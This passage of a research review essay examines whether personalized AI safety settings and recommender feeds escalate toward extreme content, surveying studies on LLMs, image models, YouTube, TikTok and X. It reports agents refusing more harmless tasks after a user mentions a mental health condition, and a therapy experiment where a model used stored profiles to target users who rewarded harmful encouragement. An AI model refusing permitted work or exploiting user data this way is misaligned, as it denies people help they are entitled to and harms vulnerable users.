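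Small percentages can also represent many people. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* puts YouTube's regular American users at about 247 million. If the 3.0% figure applied to all of them, about 7.4 million people would have had a rabbit hole event during the study. This estimate is rough because the participants were adults using desktop browsers, and a single video was enough to count. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, using a different list of channels, estimated that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right content on a desktop in an average month, by any route. Neither number measures how many people changed their views.

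Experiments that change what people see can separate demand from influence more clearly. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports one in which showing posts at random cut heavy viewers' exposure to toxic posts by 49%, but users shared such posts at a higher rate, which offset part of the reduction.

### Loosening a default that never fit

The viewers Munger and Phillips describe wanted content that the available media did not offer. A default filter can put users in the same position. In AI Dungeon, for example, an adult who wants a war story with realistic injuries has to loosen the default setting. That first change may only correct a default that the company chose without knowing anything about the player.

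Tastes in sensitive material vary widely. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) combined film ratings with viewers' content warnings. Judging by their ratings, about 57% of a random sample of 1,000 users had one preference between films with and without blood or gore, and 43% had the opposite preference. The paper is inconsistent about which group preferred gore, but either way, one default would suit many people badly. On a fan fiction site, about 73% of sampled users interacted more with works labeled as pornography. Readers of that site are hardly typical of the public, which is a reason to be careful about carrying a default from one service to another.

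Corrections of this kind can look like a ratchet in a company's statistics. Suppose 100 adults start at level 1 of 3. Forty prefer level 1, 35 prefer level 2 and 25 prefer level 3. Each week, a tenth of those still at the wrong level find the menu and switch to the level they want. The average level rises from 1.00 to about 1.55 after ten weeks and 1.75 after twenty, and approaches 1.85. Every switch is upward, even though nobody's preferences have changed. If the same people had started at level 3, the average would have fallen toward 1.85 instead.

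A rise in average permissiveness therefore doesn't prove there is a ratchet. The timing of changes is more informative. Someone correcting a bad default should usually change the setting once, soon after discovering it. Repeated increases over many months are harder to explain this way, though a new project can cause them, as it did for Ines. Similarly, when software infers the limit, it may start with a cautious one and loosen it while learning an adult's existing tastes, but the limit should level off once the software has learned them.

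A user's later behavior cannot refute the demand explanation, because after any loosening someone can say that the user wanted the stronger material all along. The explanation needs evidence from before the change, such as a survey of what people wanted when they joined. Even then, the first increase might correct a default that was too strict, while later ones reflect tastes that the system helped to create.

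The argument is also much weaker when users set the limit themselves. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, had already said what she wanted. If she loosens that limit, she may have good reasons, but she isn't correcting a default that somebody else chose.

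## The view that personal settings make people safer

People who think personal settings make users safer see a uniform standard as riskier, because the same answer can suit one person and endanger another. They think a uniform standard fails the people whom a wrong answer would harm most.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money, modeled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another model rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user but about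 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. Clients with low vulnerability scored 5 or 6, so for them the generic rating was, if anything, too cautious.

Describing the user's circumstances only partly solved this problem. When the researchers added as many as five facts about the client to each question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The facts users said they would mention were nearly the same as those professionals considered most relevant, so poor choices about what to disclose don't explain the gap. No expert checked the model's ratings, and the exact sizes of these differences could easily change with another judge, but the drop for highly vulnerable clients appeared for all three models and both subjects.

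### What a model gains from knowing the user

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of giving the model a full profile of the user. Their test set, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios in seven domains: life, education, careers, relationships, money, health and social situations. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario pairs a question with up to ten facts about the person asking, such as age, profession, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion. In one, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love.

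Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered with and without these facts. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, emotional empathy and fit with the user's circumstances. It always had the full profile when rating, even if the answering model had not. The safety score, an average of the three ratings, rose from 2.79 without the facts to 4.00 with them, a gain of 43.2%.

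The answers did improve, but the scoring method partly guarantees this. A model that is given only the question about the partner isn't told that the user is 23 and anxious, yet it loses points for not taking that into account. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings on 350 cases and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.92), which shows that GPT-4o applies the scale much as people do. This agreement doesn't establish that a 43.2% higher score means 43.2% less harm. The score also doesn't measure permissiveness, since it doesn't count how many harmful requests a model refuses.

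Asking for ten facts before every answer would be slow and intrusive, so Wu and colleagues also built RAISE, a method for choosing what to ask. It looks for the sequence of questions $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{Safety}(q, U_\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |U_\pi| \le B$$

where $q$ is the user's original question, $U_\pi$ is the set of facts the system learns by following the sequence, and $B$ is the maximum number of facts it may request. Searching for a good sequence takes many calls to a language model. (There are 120 ways to choose just three facts out of ten.) RAISE therefore does the search in advance on sample questions and stores the best sequence for each. When a real user writes, it finds similar questions in the store and uses their sequences as a guide. After each reply, the model judges whether it knows enough to answer safely.

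The average score rose from 2.86 to 3.56 when the models could ask for more information before answering, and to 3.77 when they also used the stored sequences. The total gain was 31.6%, with an average of 2.7 questions per user. Most of that gain came from letting the models ask questions at all. In a separate test of single facts about the user, emotional state and mental health were among the most useful, and they are also among the most private.

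Every scenario in the PENGUIN benchmark ends after one answer, and the user's profile is accurate from the start. An assistant with long-term memory builds its own profile over months, and can get it wrong or fail to update it. The benchmark cannot test whether repeated personalization changes what people ask for, or whether accumulated memories weaken the assistant's refusals.

### How a system can fit its limits to one person

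*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that varies how much sensitive material an image generator produces. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The researchers wanted one model to produce different pictures for different users from the same prompt.

The researchers first created 1,000 fictional users by sampling attributes such as age, gender, religion and health. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to predict what each user would ban or allow in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking images and propaganda. They did not personalize three other categories, including illegal activity, because they thought a model should suppress those for everyone.

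Next they made pairs of images. For a concept such as a riot, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe version of the same scene, and an image generator drew both. Call the harmful image $x^h$ and the safe one $x^s$. The user's profile determines which of them training treats as the preferred image, $x^+$, and which as the rejected image, $x^-$:

$$(x^+, x^-) = \begin{cases} (x^s, x^h) & \text{if the prompt is safe} \\ (x^s, x^h) & \text{if the prompt is unsafe and the user bans the category} \\ (x^h, x^s) & \text{if the prompt is unsafe and the user allows the category} \end{cases}$$

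The same two riot pictures therefore teach the model opposite lessons for two different users.

The third step turns each profile into a list of 4,096 numbers and feeds it into the image model through a small added component called an adapter. The original model is left unchanged. The adapter adds a signal to the one from the text prompt, so the picture depends on both the request and the user.

Finally, the researchers trained the adapter. Let $\ell(x)$ be the adapted model's error when it removes noise from image $x$ for a given user, and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ the error of a frozen reference copy. Training pushes the following quantity down:

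$$\Delta = \left[\ell(x^+) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)\right] - \left[\ell(x^-) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)\right]$$

$\Delta$ is negative when the model has improved more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. After training, swapping in another user's numbers produces a different picture from the same prompt.

Lei and colleagues compared five user profiles, ranging from a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content to a five-year-old girl for whom all seven content categories are banned. On the larger of their two image models, the probability of an inappropriate image was 0.58 before training, 0.39 under the most permissive profile and 0.10 under the strictest. With a safety method that treats all users alike, it was 0.47. Because even the most permissive profile made the model stricter overall, the experiment is better evidence that a system can tighten by different amounts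 for different people than that it can loosen safely.

It followed individual profiles less reliably. An image passed if it contained nothing the user had banned and included any allowed material the prompt requested. About 68% passed, compared with 57% for the best alternative, in which a language model rewrote each prompt to suit the user. On the smaller image model, lists of banned and allowed categories helped more than demographic information. The pass rate was 38% with demographics alone, 51% with the lists alone, and 64% with both. Another serious limitation is that the users were invented. One test profile has a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression banning sexual content, which may be right for many such women but is still a stereotype.

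*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts safety limits to each user in recommenders that discuss films and games. In its example, someone with a severe phobia of firearms wants a film about a woman fighting monsters for an eight-year-old girl. *Resident Evil* matches the plot but contains guns, so *Coraline* is a better choice. The researchers trained models to infer such sensitivities from the conversation and remove titles that parents' guides and crowdsourced content warnings showed to be unsuitable. Of the top five film recommendations from GPT-5.2, which had no such training, 35.1% violated the user's constraint, compared with 1.2% from a much smaller model trained this way. The smaller model's top ten included slightly fewer of the films that Reddit users had recommended for the same requests (11% against 14%). Because the safety step only removes titles, it can make the recommendations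 too narrow but cannot make them more extreme.

*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) relaxes limits for people whose work requires it. A question about a sample of the Nipah virus may be worrying from a stranger but routine from a vaccine researcher. The provider checks the researcher's credentials and loads an add-on that reduces refusals in the approved field. When Tan and colleagues authorized chemistry on a Llama model, refusals of chemistry questions fell from 96% to 7%, while refusals of cybersecurity questions stayed near 98%. But refusals of biology questions also fell, from 93% to 75%, although nobody had authorized biology. The scheme also assumes that the provider can reliably tell who qualifies, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge is an open problem.

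### The case for letting adults decide

Overly strict filters also block legitimate requests from people without special credentials. Lei and colleagues mention an artist exploring difficult themes and a teacher who needs accurate pictures of anatomy. Refusing such requests, known as over-refusal, looks like success in any test that counts only harmful answers.

The argument from autonomy applies even to people who have no professional reason to change their settings. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) draws on a position from debates about content moderation that people should control what they see, even if others would find it offensive, except for the most harmful and illegal material. On this view, an adult who enjoys gory horror shouldn't have to explain that preference to the company.

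But Kirk and colleagues distinguish preferences that people state from preferences that software infers from their behavior. They don't assume that personalization gives people what they would endorse on reflection, particularly when it relies on inference. The autonomy argument therefore supports letting people choose their own content settings much more strongly than it supports having software change those settings for them.

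Developers usually train models on the pooled judgments of many raters. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that this produces a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct and serves the minority badly. Raters are also disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking. An average standard can be too loose as well as too strict. One of Tan and colleagues' test cases is an Arab publisher who wants a model to avoid pork and alcohol, which ordinary safety rules permit.

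Gârbacea would let style, tone and level of detail follow the user, but keep factual accuracy and protection from serious harm the same for everyone. Sensitive content, where a permissiveness ratchet would occur, falls between these, and Gârbacea accepts personalizing it only with transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns. Gârbacea also recognizes that a system could gradually shift people's preferences toward whatever is profitable, but replies that uniform models manipulate people too, by making them more alike. That may be true, but a uniform limit doesn't change each time one user responds to it.

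### Vulnerability and taste

Most of the evidence that personalization makes people safer concerns vulnerability. The studies by Kempermann, Wu and Hao and their colleagues use facts that make a person easier to hurt, such as debt, depression or a phobia. Learning such a fact gives a system reason to be more careful, while learning that someone likes violent stories gives it reason to write more of them. We can infer little about the second kind of adaptation from a study showing that the first reduces harm.

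Taste can also tighten limits, as when a viewer dislikes gore, and low vulnerability can justify loosening them. A ratchet depends on whether each change creates a reason for another in the same direction. A warning about a risky loan doesn't increase the user's debts, so it gives the assistant no reason to tighten further. Violent stories might increase the reader's appetite for violence, which would give the assistant a reason to loosen again. Professional authorization avoids this loop because asking more questions doesn't make a vaccine researcher more qualified.

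The two kinds of adaptation can conflict within one person. Suppose a man tells his assistant that he has been depressed for months, and every night he asks for a bleaker story about suicide. Adapting to his taste means writing it, whereas adapting to his condition means being careful. A system rewarded for keeping him reading would tend to follow his taste, even if he would rather lose the habit. (Which of those preferences should count is a separate question.)

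Tightening safety settings can also make an assistant less helpful with harmless tasks. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, sometimes preceded by a short description of the user as a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. One version of the description added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Agents generally completed less of the harmful work when given the description, and often less still with the extra sentence, although the effects were modest and not always statistically reliable. They also refused more of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average score on the harmless tasks fell from 59.5% with no description to 50.7% with the description and 44.6% with the extra sentence. Someone who mentions an illness may therefore get less help with ordinary work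 without being any safer.

For young users, people disagree about whether companies can be trusted to adapt their products to users' vulnerabilities at all. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) describes a debate among scholars, state policymakers and the technology industry. The scholars it cites distinguish feeds that keep a teenager scrolling from systems designed to identify why the teenager is scrolling. Someone on their phone at 2 a.m. may be lonely or anxious, and software that tracks their usual habits could suggest a break at the right moment. Policymakers worry that this requires intimate data about moods, movements and friendships, and that a company could use the same data to exploit a teenager's need for approval. Companies argue that a more personal assistant is also safer, and propose measures such as processing sensitive data on the user's device.

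The hopeful case depends on the software interpreting the teenager's behavior correctly. As FOSI points out, a teenager on the phone at 2 a.m. may just be chatting with friends. It also depends on the company's incentives, since a business that earns money from time spent on its app has little reason to recommend putting the phone down.

### Whether fixed limits can contain both

The policymakers' objection applies to adults as well. Protecting vulnerable people and exploiting them both require a system to identify them. The methods overlap too. In Personalized Safety Alignment, moving a category from a user's banned list to the allowed list reverses the training signal but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model used stored profiles to find the users who would reward harmful encouragement, so knowing more about people made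 it more dangerous to some of them. Stored information can cause problems even when it doesn't describe a weakness. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that personal context can make a harmful request look legitimate.

The usual reply is that fixed limits can contain the damage. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which no lower tier can override a higher one. The law, the top tier, rules out material such as child abuse images and incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one may allow "anti-woke" jokes and another may not. Users choose their own settings within their company's limits. Lei and colleagues similarly want a "Universal Safety Floor" that no personal preference can remove, and recommend relying more on what users explicitly choose than on what software infers. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of Kirk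 and colleagues' paper, Vidgen said that personalized models feel like an obvious win, but "only up to a point".

Fixed limits eventually stop a ratchet, but they may allow a lot of drift first. If a company permits everything up to level 10 and a user is comfortable at level 3, the system can drift seven levels without breaking a rule. The company can also change its limits, and Kirk and colleagues list profit among the motives that shape them.

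A stronger safeguard would let software tighten a limit based on an inference, but let only the user loosen it, and only within the fixed limits. Wrong guesses would still cause over-refusal, but they would not expose anyone to stronger material. ChatGPT's age prediction only partly follows this rule, because it can automatically loosen the sensitive-content setting as well as tighten it.

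## Do recommendation systems lead a steady user toward extreme content?

When a person's feed grows more extreme over several months, the person and the platform have usually both changed. A sock-puppet audit keeps the user's behavior constant. Researchers create artificial accounts, script what each one watches, likes and skips, and record what the platform shows it. If the feed changes while the script stays the same, the change came from the platform.

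A scripted account's feed can change for reasons other than the ranking software. Creators may have uploaded different videos that week, an election may have filled everyone's feed with politics, and feeds also vary at random. Auditors therefore run several identical accounts at once and compare them with accounts on another script. The script sets a rule, such as "watch every cooking video to the end", rather than a list of videos. Each cooking video the platform recommends gives the account another chance to show an interest in cooking, so the feedback loop still runs without a human user.

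An audit that uses a scripted account can show whether a system's recommendations change while the user doesn't. It can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes, because a script can't get bored, disgusted or hooked. It also can't show what people would accept, since real viewers turn down a lot of what a script clicks on.

Suppose a user watches only mild horror, at level 3 on a ten-point scale of gore. If horror grows from 10% to 70% of their feed but the films stay at level 3, the system has matched the user's interest. If the films climb to level 6, the system has escalated. Either can happen without the other. Recommenders are meant to match interests, but a ratchet requires escalation. A researcher who only counts horror films can't distinguish matching from escalation.

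### TikTok in 2025 and 2026

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days. They studied four divisive topics (the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics) and used cooking as a neutral comparison. Each divisive topic had a "support" and an "oppose" side. For US politics, this in effect meant supporting or opposing Donald Trump, whose name appears in every political search phrase the researchers used.

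Each account spent its first day searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat" and watching 25 videos that fit its assigned interest. After a day's pause, it began scrolling TikTok's For You page for about an hour a day. A language model, GPT-4.1, used each video's description and audio transcript to classify whether it fit the interest. The account watched videos that fit to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two. In tests on hand-labeled videos, GPT-4.1 got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the stance right at least 90% of the time.

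The researchers trained 32 accounts on both cooking and a divisive topic. They trained another 32 on a divisive topic only, though these still watched any cooking videos that TikTok offered. The last four watched both sides of US politics, for ten days in January 2026. (The others ran in September 2025.)

Pecher and colleagues looked for three kinds of drift. Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of the feed that matches any of the account's interests, including cooking. Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between the divisive topic and cooking. Polarisation-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of that topic.

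In the feeds of accounts trained on both cooking and divisive videos, the share of content matching that training soon reached about 70%, but almost all of it was cooking. Watching another 25 divisive videos after the third day made little difference. For accounts trained only on a divisive topic, the results depended heavily on the topic. Eight accounts covered each topic, and over 15 days they saw the following.

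| Topic | Videos on the topic | Course of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none at any point; cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few at the start, then cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | Rose at first; cooking dominated after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Held at roughly 60–80% after the first day |

The leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses, around 20 to 30 million, yet vaccine videos faded and political ones stayed, so popularity alone doesn't explain the contrast. TikTok also seems to restrict some topics directly. When the researchers tested search phrases, those about climate change often brought up a notice that the topic was unavailable. The script contributed too, because the accounts liked and bookmarked every cooking video they were shown. Someone who cared about the climate and skipped the cooking videos might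 have ended up with a different feed.

Accounts trained on one side of a topic showed no drift toward either side. In US politics, they kept seeing mostly their own side, and TikTok treated the two sides alike. Some groups saw too few relevant videos to judge. Accounts trained on flat-earth debunking averaged eight in 15 days, and accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos averaged two. The feeds of the four accounts that watched both political sides leaned anti-Trump, moving from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from 1 (all pro-Trump) to −1 (all anti-Trump). If the score is the pro-Trump share minus the anti-Trump share, anti-Trump videos rose from about 85% to 90% of the political material. Pecher and colleagues think events in the US at the time may explain some of the lean.

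The researchers recorded only which side a video took, not how extreme it was, so "no drift" has a narrow meaning here. A right-wing feed could move from tax policy to calls for violence without changing its score. The audit is good evidence about matching and TikTok pushing some topics out, but it hardly tests escalation within a topic.

The study has other limits. Its accounts were new and may have received a more experimental mix than established ones do, and all of them used American connections. Cooking was the only neutral topic, and it was extremely popular. The accounts gave their strongest signals (watching, liking and bookmarking) together, so nobody can tell which one mattered. The study also lasted only two weeks, which is short for a process that people fear may take months.

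### The YouTube audits

The early audits that made YouTube's "rabbit hole" a research subject did not use accounts trained on a viewing history. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019, then simulated visitors who started at one channel and followed five recommendations at random. Visitors who started at an alt-lite channel came across an alt-right channel in about 4% of runs when they followed recommended channels, and in about 0.05% when they followed recommended videos. The video figure may be too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations that led to channels outside the study, which made up at least three-quarters of all video recommendations.

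The same researchers found that real people did move toward more extreme content. They followed people who had commented only on videos from the alt-lite or the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcasters who discuss contentious subjects, in 2017. More than 60,000 of them, about 12% of those the researchers could track, later commented on alt-right videos. Comments can't show why they moved, though, and the researchers accept that their work gives little insight into the cause.

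A visitor with no watch history represents real users poorly, because the system has no data with which to personalize recommendations. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) therefore used 100,000 trained accounts in five political groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos from its group for 30 seconds apiece. The researchers recorded each account's homepage, then started the account on a random video and had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

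They scored each video by who shared it on Twitter. Let $L$ and $R$ be the numbers of well-known left-wing and right-wing figures that those people followed:

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

The score runs from −1 to +1. A video whose sharers follow 90 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones gets +0.8.

The homepages matched the training well. The first recommendation was a very left video for 58% of the very left accounts, and a very right video for 65.5% of the very right ones. Over the 20 steps, the average slant of the matching videos became slightly more extreme, moving from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very right accounts. It didn't become more extreme for the three more moderate groups.

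Very right accounts also saw 37% more very right videos at the end of the trail than at its start. This looks more like the software fitting its suggestions to the account's history than steadily pushing it toward more extreme videos, because the trail started from a video chosen at random from all five groups and the excess was largest at the first step (70%).

The more worrying result concerned channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of accounts encountered at least one along the way. With a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps, about a third of accounts would encounter such a channel even without escalation. But the rate roughly doubled before falling again, which is modest evidence of escalation. The lists are broad, however, and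 include categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" alongside "QAnon".

In an earlier version of the same study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". They based this on shifts from −0.80 to −0.86 and from +0.78 to +0.83. In the published version the shifts were somewhat smaller, and the researchers called them too small to matter much for democracy.

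None of this shows what a user would have watched without the recommendations. As Efstratiou and colleagues note, critics of automated audits object that ranking software reflects what its users have chosen, so researchers have to account for user behavior before blaming the algorithm. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 real viewing histories, about three-quarters of them from people who watched a lot of far-right material, and had four logged-in accounts copy the first 60 videos of each, which gave all four the same history on YouTube. One account then copied the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations: the top "up next" video, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

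If $y^{\text{user}}$ is the average partisanship of what the copying account watched and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is the average for an account following recommendations, then the person's own contribution is

$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{user}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

A positive value means that the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have served. The value was positive for all three kinds of recommendation. It was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos and small for viewers of centrist news. People who had just watched several far-right videos close together also went on to choose more partisan videos than the recommendations offered. This helps explain why such binges predicted later viewing in the browsing histories. The binge seems to signal a change in the person, and the recommender didn't drive what followed.

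A second experiment comes closer to testing for a ratchet because it measured whether recommendations recover when a user's viewing changes. Accounts copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to copying a centrist one. Far-right suggestions had disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, so the sidebar shows no sign of a ratchet. A few still appeared on the homepage 90 videos later, and homepages took longer to recover when the far-right history was 120 videos long. To show an asymmetry, researchers would also need to compare the speed of this recovery with how quickly far-right suggestions first appeared.

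The results apply to desktop YouTube in early 2023, after the company's 2019 changes, and to accounts that compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The comparison also has the same weakness as the browsing panels, because YouTube may have helped form the preferences reflected in the real person's 60 videos. If it did, and it now recommends milder videos, it would look like a moderating influence despite having helped create those preferences.

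That restraint may depend on the ranking software. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder recommendations collected by such accounts to suit the person's viewing history. Two of the three moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had already watched some. The third, which tends to decline openly partisan requests, did not. Adding an instruction to broaden the list and demote such videos reduced the problem with all three. The videos were labeled automatically, and human reviewers agreed with only 62% of the problematic labels, but the experiment illustrates how better matching can raise someone's exposure to extreme material. The models were following past tastes, and the researchers didn't test whether they would go on to recommend increasingly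 extreme videos.

### What people click on and what they say they want

A feed needs some signal to match content to users, and most feeds use engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well this gives people what they say they want. They collected the paired Twitter feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues later reanalyzed, and asked each user about the top ten tweets in each feed. Participants rated the tweets in mixed order, without being told which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

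In the preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that tweets in the algorithm's feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (based on how much the chronological tweets varied). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and reading them made people feel worse about their political opponents. People liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly better overall (by 0.06) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18).

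This is a gap at one moment, so it isn't escalation like that in the horror example. But it does show that a feed can give users stronger content than they would choose, even when they have picked whom to follow. A system that inferred someone's safety setting from clicks could likewise make it more permissive than that person would choose.

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Following people's stated preferences would therefore have kept much of the anger that didn't bother them. A full-scale version might turn out differently, because this one drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which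 Twitter had already selected for engagement.

A newer study suggests where the gap might come from. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as tradition, caring and security, and measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from followed accounts broadly reflected the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote ones that went against the users' values (−0.15). A replication found the same for Democrats, but for Republicans the promoted posts slightly matched their values.

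Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fit their values. The posts they replied to fit their values less well, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with posts they dislike could be shown more of them and argue more, in a feedback loop driven by behavior they don't endorse. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

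### Why the results conflict

Haroon and colleagues trained YouTube accounts by watching both political sides equally and got homepages that leaned clearly right. Pecher and colleagues did much the same on TikTok in January 2026 and got feeds that leaned against Trump. Either the platform or the year could explain the difference. Pecher and colleagues also cite an audit from the 2024 presidential race in which TikTok pushed even left-leaning accounts toward Republican content. Findings from this kind of study go out of date quickly. A 2025 paper by several of the same researchers has the subtitle "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings".

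Topic matters at least as much. On TikTok, in the same month and with the same script, political videos filled the feed and climate videos disappeared, so no single answer would have been right for the whole platform.

An audit's result can depend on how its automated accounts are scripted to behave. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos didn't get meaningfully partisan feeds. When accounts searched for partisan channels first and then watched, 17 of 20 did. An auditor who had stopped at the pilot might have concluded that TikTok barely personalizes political content. Scripted accounts also tend to like content and never argue with it, so audits that use them would miss the loop that Epstein and colleagues suspect.

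The answer also depends on how extremeness is measured. On the same trails, Haroon and colleagues found that their slant score stayed almost flat while the measure based on their channel lists doubled. The slant score measures how one-sided a video's audience is, so a calm lecture popular with committed conservatives can score higher than a furious rant watched by both sides. The lists catch some of what the slant score misses, but only for channels that somebody has already labeled. Neither measure would work for gore or sexual content, where the question is how explicit an item is.

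Some results appear to conflict only because they use different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared YouTube's recommendations with a balanced feed and found that YouTube offered a very right-wing account mostly right-wing videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the recommendations with what a real far-right viewer would pick and found that the recommended videos were milder.

A feed can fill with one subject (matching) without becoming more extreme (escalation), and the audits agree more than their headlines do once the two are separated. Most audits that trained accounts found strong matching, at least for material the platform would show. There is much less evidence of escalation, and it consists mainly of the small increase in problematic channels.

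### Material closer to a safety setting

Findings about political content are an imperfect guide to how recommenders handle self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content, which safety settings usually restrict. Platforms have rules against much of this material, so their filters may remove the most extreme items before the recommender ranks anything. Filters may also limit material that ranking for engagement would promote. The disappearance of climate and vaccine videos on TikTok suggests that a platform can remove a topic from a feed even when an account seeks it out.

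A feed that matches a user's interests could also harm them without becoming more extreme. A feed in which 70% of videos are about cooking does no harm to someone who likes cooking, but the same share of dieting videos could be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder, even if each video is mild and none is stronger than the last. Auditors who looked only for escalation would miss this danger.

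Yan and Wu describe an audit of TikTok by Gong and others (2025). For broad interests such as food and beauty, TikTok recommended more and more similar videos. For war and mental health, the auditors found no evidence that recommendations led toward extreme content. This could be because TikTok limits sensitive topics, or because it has fewer such videos to recommend.

Pecher and colleagues mention another 2025 audit of TikTok, by Linda Xue and others, which found no difference between young people's and adults' accounts in exposure to harmful content. This could mean that both groups saw very little. If both saw a substantial amount, any limits applied to accounts registered to minors gave them no measurable extra protection.

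## Does exposure change people, and does the change reverse?

A scripted account has no tastes to change, so only studies of people can show whether exposure changes anyone. The most informative studies assign feeds at random, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them was caused by the feeds. To test for a ratchet, researchers would also have to remove the exposure and see whether people return to where they began.

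### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between a "For you" feed, which an algorithm selects and orders, and a "Following" feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 of them finished. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

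The table shows the effect of each switch, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
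| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

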